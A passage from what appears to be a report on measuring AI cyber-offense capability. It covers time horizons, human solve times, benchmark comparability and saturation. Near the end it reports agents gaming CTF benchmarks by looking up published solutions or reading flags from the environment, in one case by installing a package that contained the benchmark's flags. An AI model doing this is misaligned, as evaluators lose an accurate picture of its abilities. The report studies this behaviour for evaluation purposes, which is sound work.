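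A rank also doesn't show how hard a problem a system can solve. Someone would have to rate the challenges GPT-5 solved at ASIS to learn whether they would take an expert one hour or ten. And once an AI system has solved every challenge, a contest can't show how far it is ahead of the best human team.

RAND's design has some of the advantages of both approaches. RAND recorded how people performed under fixed conditions and kept the challenges, so it could run later agents on them without recruiting more people. If evaluators timed experts in the same way, one experiment would provide both a direct comparison and the human baseline needed for a time horizon.

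## Are the tasks that people find hard also hard for AI?

Time horizons and expertise tiers both rely on the assumption that tasks that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too. Evaluators can test this by comparing how hard each task in a suite is for people and for AI. Few evaluators publish the task-by-task results needed to do this for hacking, so some of the best evidence comes from software, video and office tasks.

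### Ways to measure the match

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same tasks match. Here, one ordering is by how long the tasks take people, and the other is by how often an AI system fails them. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how much a fitted success curve helps to predict individual attempts:

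pseudo-R² = 1 − ln *L*₁ / ln *L*₀

Here *L*₁ is the probability of the observed results under the fitted curve, and *L*₀ is their probability if every task had the same chance of success. The value is 0 if human time doesn't help predict success. It approaches 1 only if the curve predicts almost every success and failure with near certainty.

A low pseudo-R² can therefore occur alongside a high rank correlation. For the invented agent that attempted seven tasks ten times each and had a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the rank correlation between human time and failure rate is 0.90, but the pseudo-R² is only 0.25. The pseudo-R² is low because even a correct prediction of 67% leaves the outcome of the next attempt uncertain.

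Evaluators can also look at scatter, which is how much AI difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same time. If the scatter is large, an agent may always solve one hour-long task and never solve another. Scatter flattens the fitted curve of AI success against human time, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the curve's slope to judge how well human time predicts AI difficulty. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's own suite, which means that each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.8. If a doubling divides the odds by less than 1.28 for most models, METR considers the relationship too weak for a time horizon to be very meaningful.

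### Evidence from hacking tasks

Peters found a pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40 for the models in his 2025 study, which he considers a good fit. But his tasks range from half a second to 25 hours, or more than 17 doublings, and one would expect one-line commands to be easier than day-long puzzles. The format also changes with length, since the 362 terminal tasks all take people 4 minutes or less and all the longer tasks are CTFs. Peters also assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every CTF, which makes human time look more predictive for those two models.

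Many of Peters's human times also came from an AI model's estimates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well language models judge the difficulty of exam questions for students. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulty, and the models agreed more with each other than with the human data. If the same is true of hacking tasks, AI estimates of human times may partly measure what models find hard. Peters's fit is good evidence that AI finds CTFs harder than terminal commands, as human times would predict, but weak evidence that it finds a 3-hour CTF harder than a 30-minute one.

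Cybench uses human solve times from real competitions. In 2024, models solved some of the tasks that took people up to 11 minutes and none that took longer, but among the shorter tasks, human time was a poor guide to which ones models would solve. AISI acknowledges that AI fails some tasks that people finish quickly, and that it easily completes some that people find hard, but doesn't report a correlation between human and AI difficulty for its suite.

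Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with other models on 50 private challenges that Irregular had rated for difficulty. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, roughly half to two thirds of the 21 medium ones, and one to six of the 14 hard ones. Only one model solved the single expert challenge. Irregular's ratings therefore predicted difficulty well for most of the models.

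Beam was an exception. It solved fewer easy challenges than most other models (9, or 64%) and only about half of the medium ones, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. It still solved a larger share of the easy challenges than of the hard ones, where no model solved more than 43%.

Chance is unlikely to explain Beam's failures on the easy challenges. If Beam had a 95% chance of solving each one, it would fail five or more of the 14 less than once in 2,000 tests. Its high rank on the hard challenges is less surprising, because one or two extra solves can move a model up several places when the totals range from one to six.

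Reflection AI removed collections of exploits and malware code from Beam's training data and trained the model to refuse some hacking requests. Either step could hurt performance most on routine tasks, which other models may solve with well-known techniques. Reflection AI didn't test this explanation. It also hadn't tuned its scaffold for security tasks, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a single ability score wouldn't distinguish Beam from a model that is average at both easy and hard challenges.

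### Reversals by chance

Even if human solve time perfectly predicted an AI agent's chance of success, the agent would sometimes fail a shorter task and solve a longer one. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving a task that takes people one hour and a 40% chance of solving one that takes them two hours. If it attempts each task once, it has a 16% chance of failing the shorter one and solving the longer one. With ten attempts at each, it still has a 13% chance of solving the longer task more often than the shorter one.

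A table of many models and tasks will therefore almost always contain some reversals. In *AIRTBench*, for example, three models solved a challenge called "turtle", which took people 1,296.5 hours on average. But each model succeeded in only 10% of its attempts, and the human figure includes time spent on other things. No model solved the two challenges with the longest human times, so at the top of the scale, human time roughly matched difficulty for the models.

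A model can also appear to do better on a harder group of tasks than on an easier one. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of medium challenges and 39% of hard ones. If each group contained about 70 challenges, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

Chance can't explain all the mismatches, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated runs on the same task agree with each other more often than its fitted success curve implies. Many tasks must therefore be consistently easier or harder for AI than their human times suggest. Evaluators can identify these tasks by repeating the runs and seeing which mismatches persist.

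### A flat stretch in METR's software tasks

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of AI difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their main model keeps METR's logistic formula with a shared slope, but replaces log₂ *t* with *d*, the task's own difficulty for AI, which is the same for every system. The model splits *d* into three parts:

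*d* = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

The function *f* gives the average AI difficulty of tasks that take humans time *t*. It can be curved, but it can't decrease as *t* increases. The family effect is the extra difficulty that related tasks share, and the task effect is whatever remains.

The fitted function rises almost in a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

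Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Statistical models that allowed the bend beat METR's straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The bend makes almost no difference for the strongest systems.

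Nguyen and Fithian also compared the steepness of *f* with the scatter around it. Their reference is a line on which human time accounts for half the variation in AI difficulty, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.71. By this standard, they consider human time a strong predictor across METR's whole suite but a weak one for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR timed people, since its times for short tasks include reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varied between tasks, tasks of similar difficulty would have different human times.

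Two horizons in the cyber studies, Peters's 6 minutes and AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch there, later models may have lengthened these horizons with a smaller gain in ability than it appears. There could also be flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

### Video questions and office work

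The match can be much weaker for other kinds of tasks. On a benchmark of questions about videos, METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark. Each doubling in the length of the relevant parts of a video was associated with a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in the success rate, which was not statistically significant.

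These results are based on video length rather than human time. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question in a few minutes, so METR leaves open whether human times would have matched better. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with human solve times, gives a more direct reason for caution. Time seemed to predict the results of the weaker GPT-4 Turbo well but hardly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relationship weakened as models came close to solving everything, so a scale that fits older models may not fit newer ones.

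*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of office tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in the job reported how long each task takes and rated the responses. A response counted as a success if a manager would probably accept it without edits.

Mertens and colleagues found an average success rate of 60%, and making a task ten times as long lowered it by only about 6.6 percentage points. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same increase in length would cut success from 60% to about 17%. In roughly half of the job families, they found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success. Their curve is probably somewhat too flat, because errors in the reported times make the relationship look weaker than it is. They also used GPT-4 to select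 tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time, which may have removed many of the long tasks that models do badly.

Neither METR's comparison of domains nor the studies by Nguyen and Fithian and by Mertens and colleagues tested a cybersecurity suite. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian didn't analyse them separately. These studies show that the match between human and AI difficulty varies between domains, so evaluators can't assume that the match found in software also applies to hacking.

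### Why human and AI difficulty differ

A model may already know a technique that people have to search for. Peters describes a Cybench task that contestants could solve using a published pair of inputs that defeats a hash function. The fastest team needed about 7.5 hours. A model that remembered the pair could skip much of that work, so the human time would overstate how hard the task is for the model.

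Models may also have memorized the solution to the task itself. Irregular keeps its challenges private to prevent this, and models still made large gains on the hard ones in 2025, which suggests they weren't just repeating published solutions. But a new challenge can depend on an old technique, so keeping challenges private doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on text about that technique.

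Agents can also repeat tedious steps quickly and without getting bored. In the university contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, agents' solve rate in forensics was about 10 percentage points higher than people's, though reverse engineering was harder for agents than for people. Many of the forensics challenges required extracting and converting data in simple steps, which an agent could repeat much faster than a person once it had a working procedure. At NeuroGrid, however, AI teams had their smallest lead in forensics, so the category may be too broad to predict who has the advantage.

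Some tasks are hard for an agent because its tools are poor. In the same contest, a commercial agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved both web challenges, while two research agents failed them even with the strongest model. The study attributes this mainly to the research agents' limited support for interactive web sessions, in which an agent must track earlier steps and respond to changing pages. The agent that Schachner and Wachter studied had similar trouble with a debugger, and ARTEMIS had trouble with a graphical interface.

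Graphical tools could make tasks much harder for AI agents. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks on graphical desktops and websites than for software and reasoning tasks. On one desktop benchmark, the developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did poorly on a website benchmark where they could read each page's structure as text, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation. Better tools may have narrowed the gap since then.

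Weak feedback is a more speculative cause. A programmer whose code fails usually gets an error message, while a hacker whose exploit fails may learn only that nothing happened. Peters suggested that this might help explain why he measured much shorter horizons for hacking than METR did for software. He didn't test this idea, and his use of first solve times may account for much of the difference. An evaluator could test it by giving agents pairs of tasks that take experts equally long, where only one task in each pair has a target that returns useful error messages.

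A single mistake can ruin a long attack. If an agent can't recover from errors and gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps. At 95% per step, its chance is only 19%. When Irregular tested Beam, the model succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular attributes such failures to models losing track of the plan, forgetting what they have learned about the target and sticking with approaches that fail.

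Newer models are better at long attacks. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Later models have finished all 32. The number of steps may also explain why human time predicts AI success better in some domains than in others. If longer tasks have more steps that depend on each other, success should fall as human time rises. But a question about a long video may take people longer than one about a short video without needing more steps. A CTF that takes people ten hours because they overlook one clue may likewise be much easier for an agent than a ten-hour attack with 30 steps.

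### Can an imperfect predictor still show a trend?

AISI defends using expert solve times as more objective than other measures of difficulty. The method can also be defended statistically, because the errors from tasks that are unusually easy or unusually hard for AI partly cancel out across a large suite. And if every model attempts the same tasks, a better model will still tend to have a longer time horizon.

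This defence works best for ranking models and showing that they are improving. It is weaker for estimating the doubling time, because the conversion from success rates to hours depends on the slope of the curve relating success to task length. Mertens and colleagues found that success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters. Their curve is so flat that this gain makes the horizon about 40 times as long, and they report a doubling time of 2.7 months. With METR's slope, the same gain would make the horizon only about 1.7 times as long.

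Flat stretches and uneven progress can also distort the trend. If models improved mainly at cryptography, the horizon for the whole suite would grow even if they made no progress on web security. AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time, which wouldn't reveal this problem, but leaving out one type of task at a time could. Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time with different tasks, which provides some reassurance, but both studies rely on human times and could have similar biases.

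### Scales built from AI results alone

Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating difficulty only from which AI systems solve which tasks, as in ordinary item response theory. They don't need to time human experts, and a task that is hard for people but easy for AI counts as easy.

When Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulties this way first and related them to human time afterwards, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of their main models. They also rescaled the abilities from their main model to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the two sets of numbers almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart would therefore look almost the same if it showed these abilities instead of hours. However, the two sets aren't fully independent, because the main model uses human time to help estimate difficulty. The close match also depends on *f* being nearly straight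 over most of its range.

The match between human and AI difficulty could be much worse for other tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty estimated from AI results with human-based measures for several sets of test questions. Most rank correlations were weak or absent, and for one set, MMLU-Pro, some were negative. An ability score based on such questions could still rank AI systems, but converting it into human solve time would produce a nearly meaningless number.

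A scale based only on AI results has its own weaknesses. If every system solves a task, or none does, evaluators can't tell how far beyond the end of the scale it lies. The difficulty ratings can also change when evaluators add new systems, especially if better tools have made one type of task easy. And the units are arbitrary, so a policymaker who learns that a model's ability rose from 2 to 3 can't tell what new attacks it might carry out.

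Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons together with a plot of each task's human time against its AI difficulty. Readers could then see where human time predicts AI success and where it doesn't. AISI could do this for hacking with the repeated runs and expert timings it already has. Each task would appear only as a point, so AISI could publish the plot without revealing the tasks.

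## Can results be compared from one benchmark to another?

Peters and AISI both used METR's method to measure the 50% time horizon of the best AI models in mid-2025 on hacking tasks, but Peters reported 6 minutes and AISI reported more than an hour. The two studies estimated that horizons double every 5 to 8 months, so a tenfold gap equals 17 to 27 months of AI progress.

### Why the two horizons differed

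The human times are probably the largest cause of the gap. First solve times influenced Peters's figures for all 190 CTFs in his study, either directly or as reference points, while AISI used estimates of how long one expert would need. In the simple model of a competition described earlier, the fastest of 100 teams was twelve times as fast as a typical team, a difference that could account for the whole gap. The real effect on Peters's horizon was probably smaller, because his 362 terminal tasks, whose times didn't come from competitions, also helped determine the curve.

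Peters's limit of 15 or 25 tool calls also shortened his horizon. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run for models of that period. If a model processes 20,000 tokens per call on average, 25 calls use 500,000 tokens, a fifth of AISI's limit. In the later studies, horizons grew by 50% to 70% with each doubling of the budget. At that rate, five times the budget would roughly triple the horizon. The effect was probably smaller in mid-2025, since older models make less use of extra tokens.

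Peters ran one attempt per task, while AISI generally averaged the results of ten. Using a single attempt makes Peters's result noisier but shouldn't make it consistently lower, because more attempts would raise the time horizon only if the evaluator counted the best one.

The effect of the task mix is harder to judge. At least 462 of Peters's 552 tasks take a person ten minutes or less, so he had little data on longer ones. His tasks were also public, and models that had seen the solutions would have had longer horizons, which makes the gap harder to explain. But Peters found that some tasks in the existing benchmarks were impossible to solve, and any he missed would have shortened the horizon.

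The two studies may also have tested different models. AISI doesn't name the models behind its trend. Peters left some models out to save money, and Claude 4 Opus, which he used to help estimate human times, isn't among the nine he tested. If AISI's best model was three months ahead of his, its horizon would be only 30% to 50% longer.

Lyptus Research's later study, which used professionals' time estimates and a larger budget than Peters's, provides a rough check. The Decoder reports a three-hour horizon for early 2026. Projecting back eight months at Lyptus's recent doubling time gives a little over an hour for June 2025. The trend was somewhat lower, because the early 2026 models were above it, but the estimate is still roughly ten times Peters's figure and close to AISI's.

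The human times and the token budget can therefore plausibly explain most of the gap. But Lyptus changed both at once and added new tasks, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. It's also unclear how much remains unexplained, because "over an hour" has no upper limit.

### What has to match

Readers comparing two results should check at least six conditions. The third column shows how much each can matter, using examples from AISI's tests and earlier calculations.

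| Condition | What to check | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time | Fastest team, typical expert or an estimate | 20 minutes or 4 hours for the same task |
| Start of the clock | When the organisers released the task or when the person opened it | A 20-minute solve recorded as 5 hours and 20 minutes |
| Token budget | Tokens, turns, money or time allowed per attempt | An 80% horizon of 2 hours or 14 hours |
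| Reliability | 50%, 80% or another success rate | A 50% horizon 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizon |
| Number of attempts | Average of all attempts or best of several | A 10% success rate or 72% with the best of 12 |
| Tools | Scaffold and software available to the agent | The same success rate with 13% of the tokens |

In AISI's work on scaffolds, the best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Agents with the same token limit can therefore have very different chances of success, depending on their scaffolds.

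Reliability is the easiest condition to correct for. AISI reported a 50% horizon of "over an hour" for mid-2025, and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. These results are consistent if 50% horizons are 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons, as METR's researchers found for software tasks. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would then be between 64 and 96 minutes.

Accounting for differences in the other conditions usually requires new tests or detailed logs. AISI recommends that evaluators report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that evaluators don't yet do so consistently. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it reached a limit.

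### One benchmark name, several tests

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because they can cover different sets of tasks. The original Cybench benchmark has 40 challenges, its online repository has 42, and developers often report results on a subset.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used a version of Cybench with 39 challenges. They ran each challenge three times, averaged the results and stopped any run that cost more than $2.10. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, instead used a mode that Cybench provides to divide the 40 original challenges into 171 subtasks. Each model had one attempt at each subtask, with at most five steps, and received the correct answer before moving on.

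The table puts their results for two Claude models next to older scores. A dash means that the table gives no limit.

| Model | Tasks | Attempts and limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 challenges | One attempt, 15 turns | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 challenges | – | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's subset | Success rate for one attempt | About 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 challenges | Average of three runs, $2.10 each | 76.2% |
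| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 subtasks | One attempt, five steps | 29.2% |

The Opus scores fall with each version listed, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Opus became worse at hacking. The 29.2% can't show whether Opus 5.5 is weaker than Opus 4.8, even though both models' scores are percentages on "Cybench" and neither counts the best of several attempts. A model that needs 20 steps to solve a challenge could succeed in Kassianik and colleagues' test but fail many of Mayoral-Vilches's subtasks.

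Mayoral-Vilches warns against comparing his results with scores that developers report from the best of several attempts. His fixed limits make the models in his study easier to compare, though the scaffold can still suit some models better than others. He attributes one model's score of 5.3% partly to how the scaffold read its answers. He also works for Alias Robotics, whose largest model scored 56.1% on the same test.

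Counting the best of three attempts can change a score much more than leaving out three challenges. A model that solves 30 of 37 challenges scores 81%. If the three missing challenges were added, the model would score between 75% and 83%, depending on how many of them it solved. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each challenge, counting the best of three attempts raises its expected score from 50% to 87.5%. If it always solves half the challenges and never solves the others, its score stays at 50%.

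The cost limit per run can change how models compare. Kassianik and colleagues recorded how much each run had cost by the time it succeeded, so they could calculate the score under a lower limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 and 76.1% with $0.80. It was about ten points ahead of Opus 4.8 at the same limit, but the two would have looked equal if one evaluator had tested DeepSeek with $0.80 and another had tested Opus with $2.10. If evaluators publish scores for a range of limits, readers can compare models at the same one.

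Refusals can reverse a ranking. When Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra 65.8%. But Terra refused in 39 of its 117 runs and Luna in only 10. In the remaining runs, Terra succeeded 77 times out of 78 and Luna 93 times out of 107. Claude Fable 5 refused every time and scored zero. Scores that include refusals describe what a user can get from the released model, while tests of models with weaker safeguards come closer to measuring ability. Excluding refusals afterwards doesn't make the two fully comparable, because a model may refuse some kinds of challenge more often than others.

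These problems also affect trend lines. Irregular charts a rise in Cybench scores from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, but some of those scores are developers' results for subsets of the challenges. Differences between the subsets can't explain an increase that large, but they could easily explain a gap of a few points between two models.

### How exam designers link different tests

Exam designers have the same problem when students take different versions of a test. If this year's average is higher than last year's, either the students were better or the questions were easier. Item response theory can separate the two, but only if something connects the versions, such as shared questions or students who took both.

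One way to compare two versions of a test is to include some of the same questions in both. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the shared questions but better on the rest, the new questions were probably easier. Another way is to have one group of students take both versions. Any difference in their scores then reflects a difference between the tests, apart from the effects of chance and practice.

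For time horizons, the second method would mean running the same models on both suites with the same scaffold and token budget. If *h*₁ is a model's horizon on the first suite and *h*₂ its horizon on the second, the simplest link is a straight line between their logarithms:

log₂ *h*₂ = *A* log₂ *h*₁ + *K*

The evaluator estimates *A* and *K* from the models that attempted both suites. Suppose three models have horizons of 3, 6 and 12 minutes on the first suite and 40, 80 and 160 minutes on the second. Then *A* is 1, and every horizon is about 13 times as long on the second suite. The evaluator would expect a fourth model with a horizon of 30 minutes on the first suite to have a horizon of about 400 minutes on the second.

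If the second set of horizons were 40, 60 and 90 minutes instead, *A* would be about 0.58, and the doubling times would differ too. A horizon that doubles every 6 months on the first suite would take about 10 months to double on the second. Running the same models on both suites could therefore also show whether two published doubling times really disagree.

This experiment would show whether Peters's 6-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as AISI's hour-long ones, but not whether the human times are right. Checking the times would require the same experts to attempt tasks from both suites. If they also needed about an hour for Peters's 6-minute tasks, the human times would account for the difference. Timing four people on each of 20 tasks per suite, at an average of two hours per attempt, would take 320 hours and cost $32,000 at $100 an hour, the top rate Lyptus offered. AISI could run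 the experiment without sharing its private tasks, because Peters's CTFs are public.

Cybench could also provide shared tasks, since several studies already use it. But Kassianik and colleagues measured a score of 94.1% for GPT-5.5, and tasks that nearly every strong model solves are of little use for comparing those models. The models' training data may also include Cybench solutions, so a link based on public tasks could make AISI's private tasks look harder than they are.

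Linking also assumes that both tests measure roughly the same ability. Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on BOTS v1, a public set of questions about investigating security incidents. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, the reverse of their order on Cybench, so no formula in which BOTS scores rise with Cybench scores can fit both models. The models may have already known some of the BOTS answers, but attacking and investigating could also require different skills. Evaluators would need to check for the same problem before linking, say, a suite of mostly cryptography tasks to one of mostly web security tasks.

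### An index without human times

Epoch AI does this kind of linking on a larger scale with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough benchmarks have tested models in common. The statistical model resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere score badly on it.

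The method still depends on the scores that go into it. An index that treated all the Cybench results above as one test would make Opus 5.5 look far too weak. Treating each version as a separate benchmark would avoid this, but the versions would need models in common. Kassianik and colleagues' table of Cybench results shares no models with Mayoral-Vilches's, so an index couldn't link their scores from those two tables alone.

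The main drawback of an index is that its scores are hard to interpret, and Peters considers ease of interpretation the point of time horizons. A ten-point gain might mean that a model can now carry out attacks that take people a week, or only that it solves more short puzzles.

Epoch can make differences easier to grasp by expressing them in months of AI progress, as it did with its separate index of hacking benchmarks. But this unit only compares models with other models, and the result depends on the benchmark. In 2025, AISI estimated that open models were 4 months behind closed ones on a general index of benchmarks and up to 8 months behind on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that developers might be tuning open models for popular benchmarks, or that open models might struggle more with long tasks.

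### Converting between tiers and hours

No evaluator seems to have published a conversion between expertise tiers and solve times. AISI is well placed to produce one because it uses both scales for its narrow cyber suite, but it reports the results separately.

The reference ranges in *BRIDGE* are the closest thing to a published conversion, but they are instructions to a language model and don't come from timing people. Murray and colleagues instead convert Cybench tasks into changes in risk. They describe attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, but don't match those levels to solve times. Their experts disagreed more about the effect of AI as the Cybench tasks became harder, so a conversion based on judgement would probably be least reliable for the hardest tasks.

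There may be no simple formula for converting between solve times and skill levels, because the two scales can rank tasks in opposite orders. Searching a large set of log files might take six hours but require only an apprentice's knowledge. Spotting an obscure flaw in a cipher might take an expert 15 minutes, while an apprentice might never find it. RAND's eight-hour trial showed that more time doesn't always make up for missing skill.

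AISI could still publish the typical solve time for each tier. Experts have been timed on over a third of its tasks. If that share applies to the full suite of 96, at least 32 tasks have been timed, or about eight per tier if they are spread evenly. If solve times within a tier follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm, eight tasks would be enough to estimate the tier's typical time to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. But individual tasks would vary much more. In a tier with a typical time of one hour, the middle 95% of tasks would take between about 9 minutes and 7 hours. Typical times could therefore help readers compare whole suites, but not identify the tier of a particular two-hour task.

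For a fuller conversion, evaluators would need to have people at each skill level attempt tasks from each tier, and record how many succeed and how long they take. They could then report, for instance, that 80% of practitioners solve a typical practitioner task, with a median time of three hours, while 10% of apprentices solve it within a working day.

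## Do the scales keep their meaning over the years?

A trend line compares models tested months or years apart. It shows growing ability only if "a task that takes an expert an hour" means about the same difficulty throughout that time. Over a few years, models become able to solve most of the tasks, solutions spread online, people start using AI themselves, and evaluators change their methods, and any of these changes can distort the trend.

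### When models outgrow the tasks

In 2024, no model working without hints solved a Cybench task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026) by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated in 2026 and reported success rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, but calculated these rates without checking how the model had found the flags. But GPT-5.5 also scored 94.1% in separate tests by Kassianik and colleagues.

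Cybench is therefore close to saturation and barely distinguishes between the strongest models. This is also a problem for risk modellers who describe a system by the hardest Cybench task it can solve, because a model that solves the hardest task in the benchmark gets the same description as a much stronger model.

AISI's narrow cyber suite is running out of hard tasks too. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in it of eight hours or more on every attempt. But a perfect record on six tasks is weak evidence that the model could solve nearly all tasks of that length. A model that could solve 80% of them would have a 26% chance of solving six chosen at random, and one that could solve 61% would have a 5% chance.

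Software tests are in a similar state. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

### Published solutions

Public tasks can become easier for models that are no better at hacking. After a competition, players publish their solutions, and developers may train later models on them. A model trained before the competition can't have this advantage, so hacking ability tends to look as if it is growing faster than it is. Agents with internet access can also look up a solution during the test.

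*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared results on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of university challenges from 2017 to 2023, with results in five live contests in 2025. Agents using three older models solved 14.4% of the public challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Memorised solutions could explain the gap, but the live contests may have been harder.

To separate the two, Lee and colleagues told two of the models to rely on reasoning and not on anything they already knew about the challenge. On the same public tasks, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That points to contamination, though chance could account for some or all of the small drop. The instruction may also have discouraged models from using ordinary security knowledge, and it can't make a model forget a solution.

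Looking up answers had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success rate on the public tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 cases in the logs where the agent had copied a flag or used a published solution. In one, it installed a software package that contained the benchmark's flags and read the one it needed.

Kouremetis and colleagues measured the same behaviour in newer models. They ran 22 models once on each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with web search available. The models submitted the right flag in 41.5% of all runs, but in only 26.1% of all runs was this without searching for a solution or looking for the flag in the test environment's own files. The researchers call the other successes cheating, although the instructions for these runs didn't forbid it.

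The gap of 15 percentage points overstates how much the models depended on looking up answers. When Kouremetis and colleagues told them to solve the tasks legitimately, the share of clean successes rose to 36%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 tasks cleanly without that instruction and 20 with it, so it had apparently been looking up answers to many tasks it could solve by itself. By this comparison, look-ups raised the average score by 6 or 7 points. If the success curve for hacking is as steep as METR's for software, an increase of that size would make a 50% horizon roughly 40% longer, while a 15-point increase would more than double it.

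*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the steps agents took on Cybench and judged that a median of 62% of the flags recovered, across six models, were genuinely earned. The share was almost the same in Kouremetis and colleagues' runs without an instruction, where 132 of 210 successes (63%) were clean.

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing public tasks with private ones. About 15% of METR's software tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects the large effect a few tasks can have on a horizon, rather than contamination.

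### Human times that get shorter

First solve times depend on what tools contestants use. Competition organisers have the best long-term records of these times. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyses six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF contest. From 2021 to 2025, the yearly median first solve time for the contest's hard challenges ranged from 40 to 340 minutes. In 2026, it was 5 minutes, and all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only speed separated them.

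The organisers didn't record who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer its use by ruling out other causes. They say that the challenges were as difficult as before, and that leaked flags can't explain the fast solves, which came too early and on challenges that were too new. A larger field doesn't seem to be the cause either, since they count 2,978 teams in 2026 and the 2025 leaderboard had 10,460, though the two figures may count teams differently. The claim about difficulty is the weakest part of the argument, because the organisers judged the difficulty themselves.

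Other contests changed in the same direction. At BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a participant's account. A year later, 16 teams solved every challenge. In Hack The Box's contest for company teams, the median time from the start of the contest to a solve fell from 26 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The challenges, the teams and their tools all changed between those years, so these data can't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

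*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at DiceCTF 2026 were first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges and openly credited their AI agents. A first solve time set this way is no longer a human time. An evaluator who uses it to rate a task, and then tests a model on that task, is partly comparing the model with AI agents.

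Before 2026, the drift was slower. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses first solve times for 423 Hack The Box machines (practice targets that players break into) released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time until someone gained full control fell by 16.5% a year, halving about every four years. The best models' cyber horizons double in less than a year, so a drift of this size would change their trend only a little.

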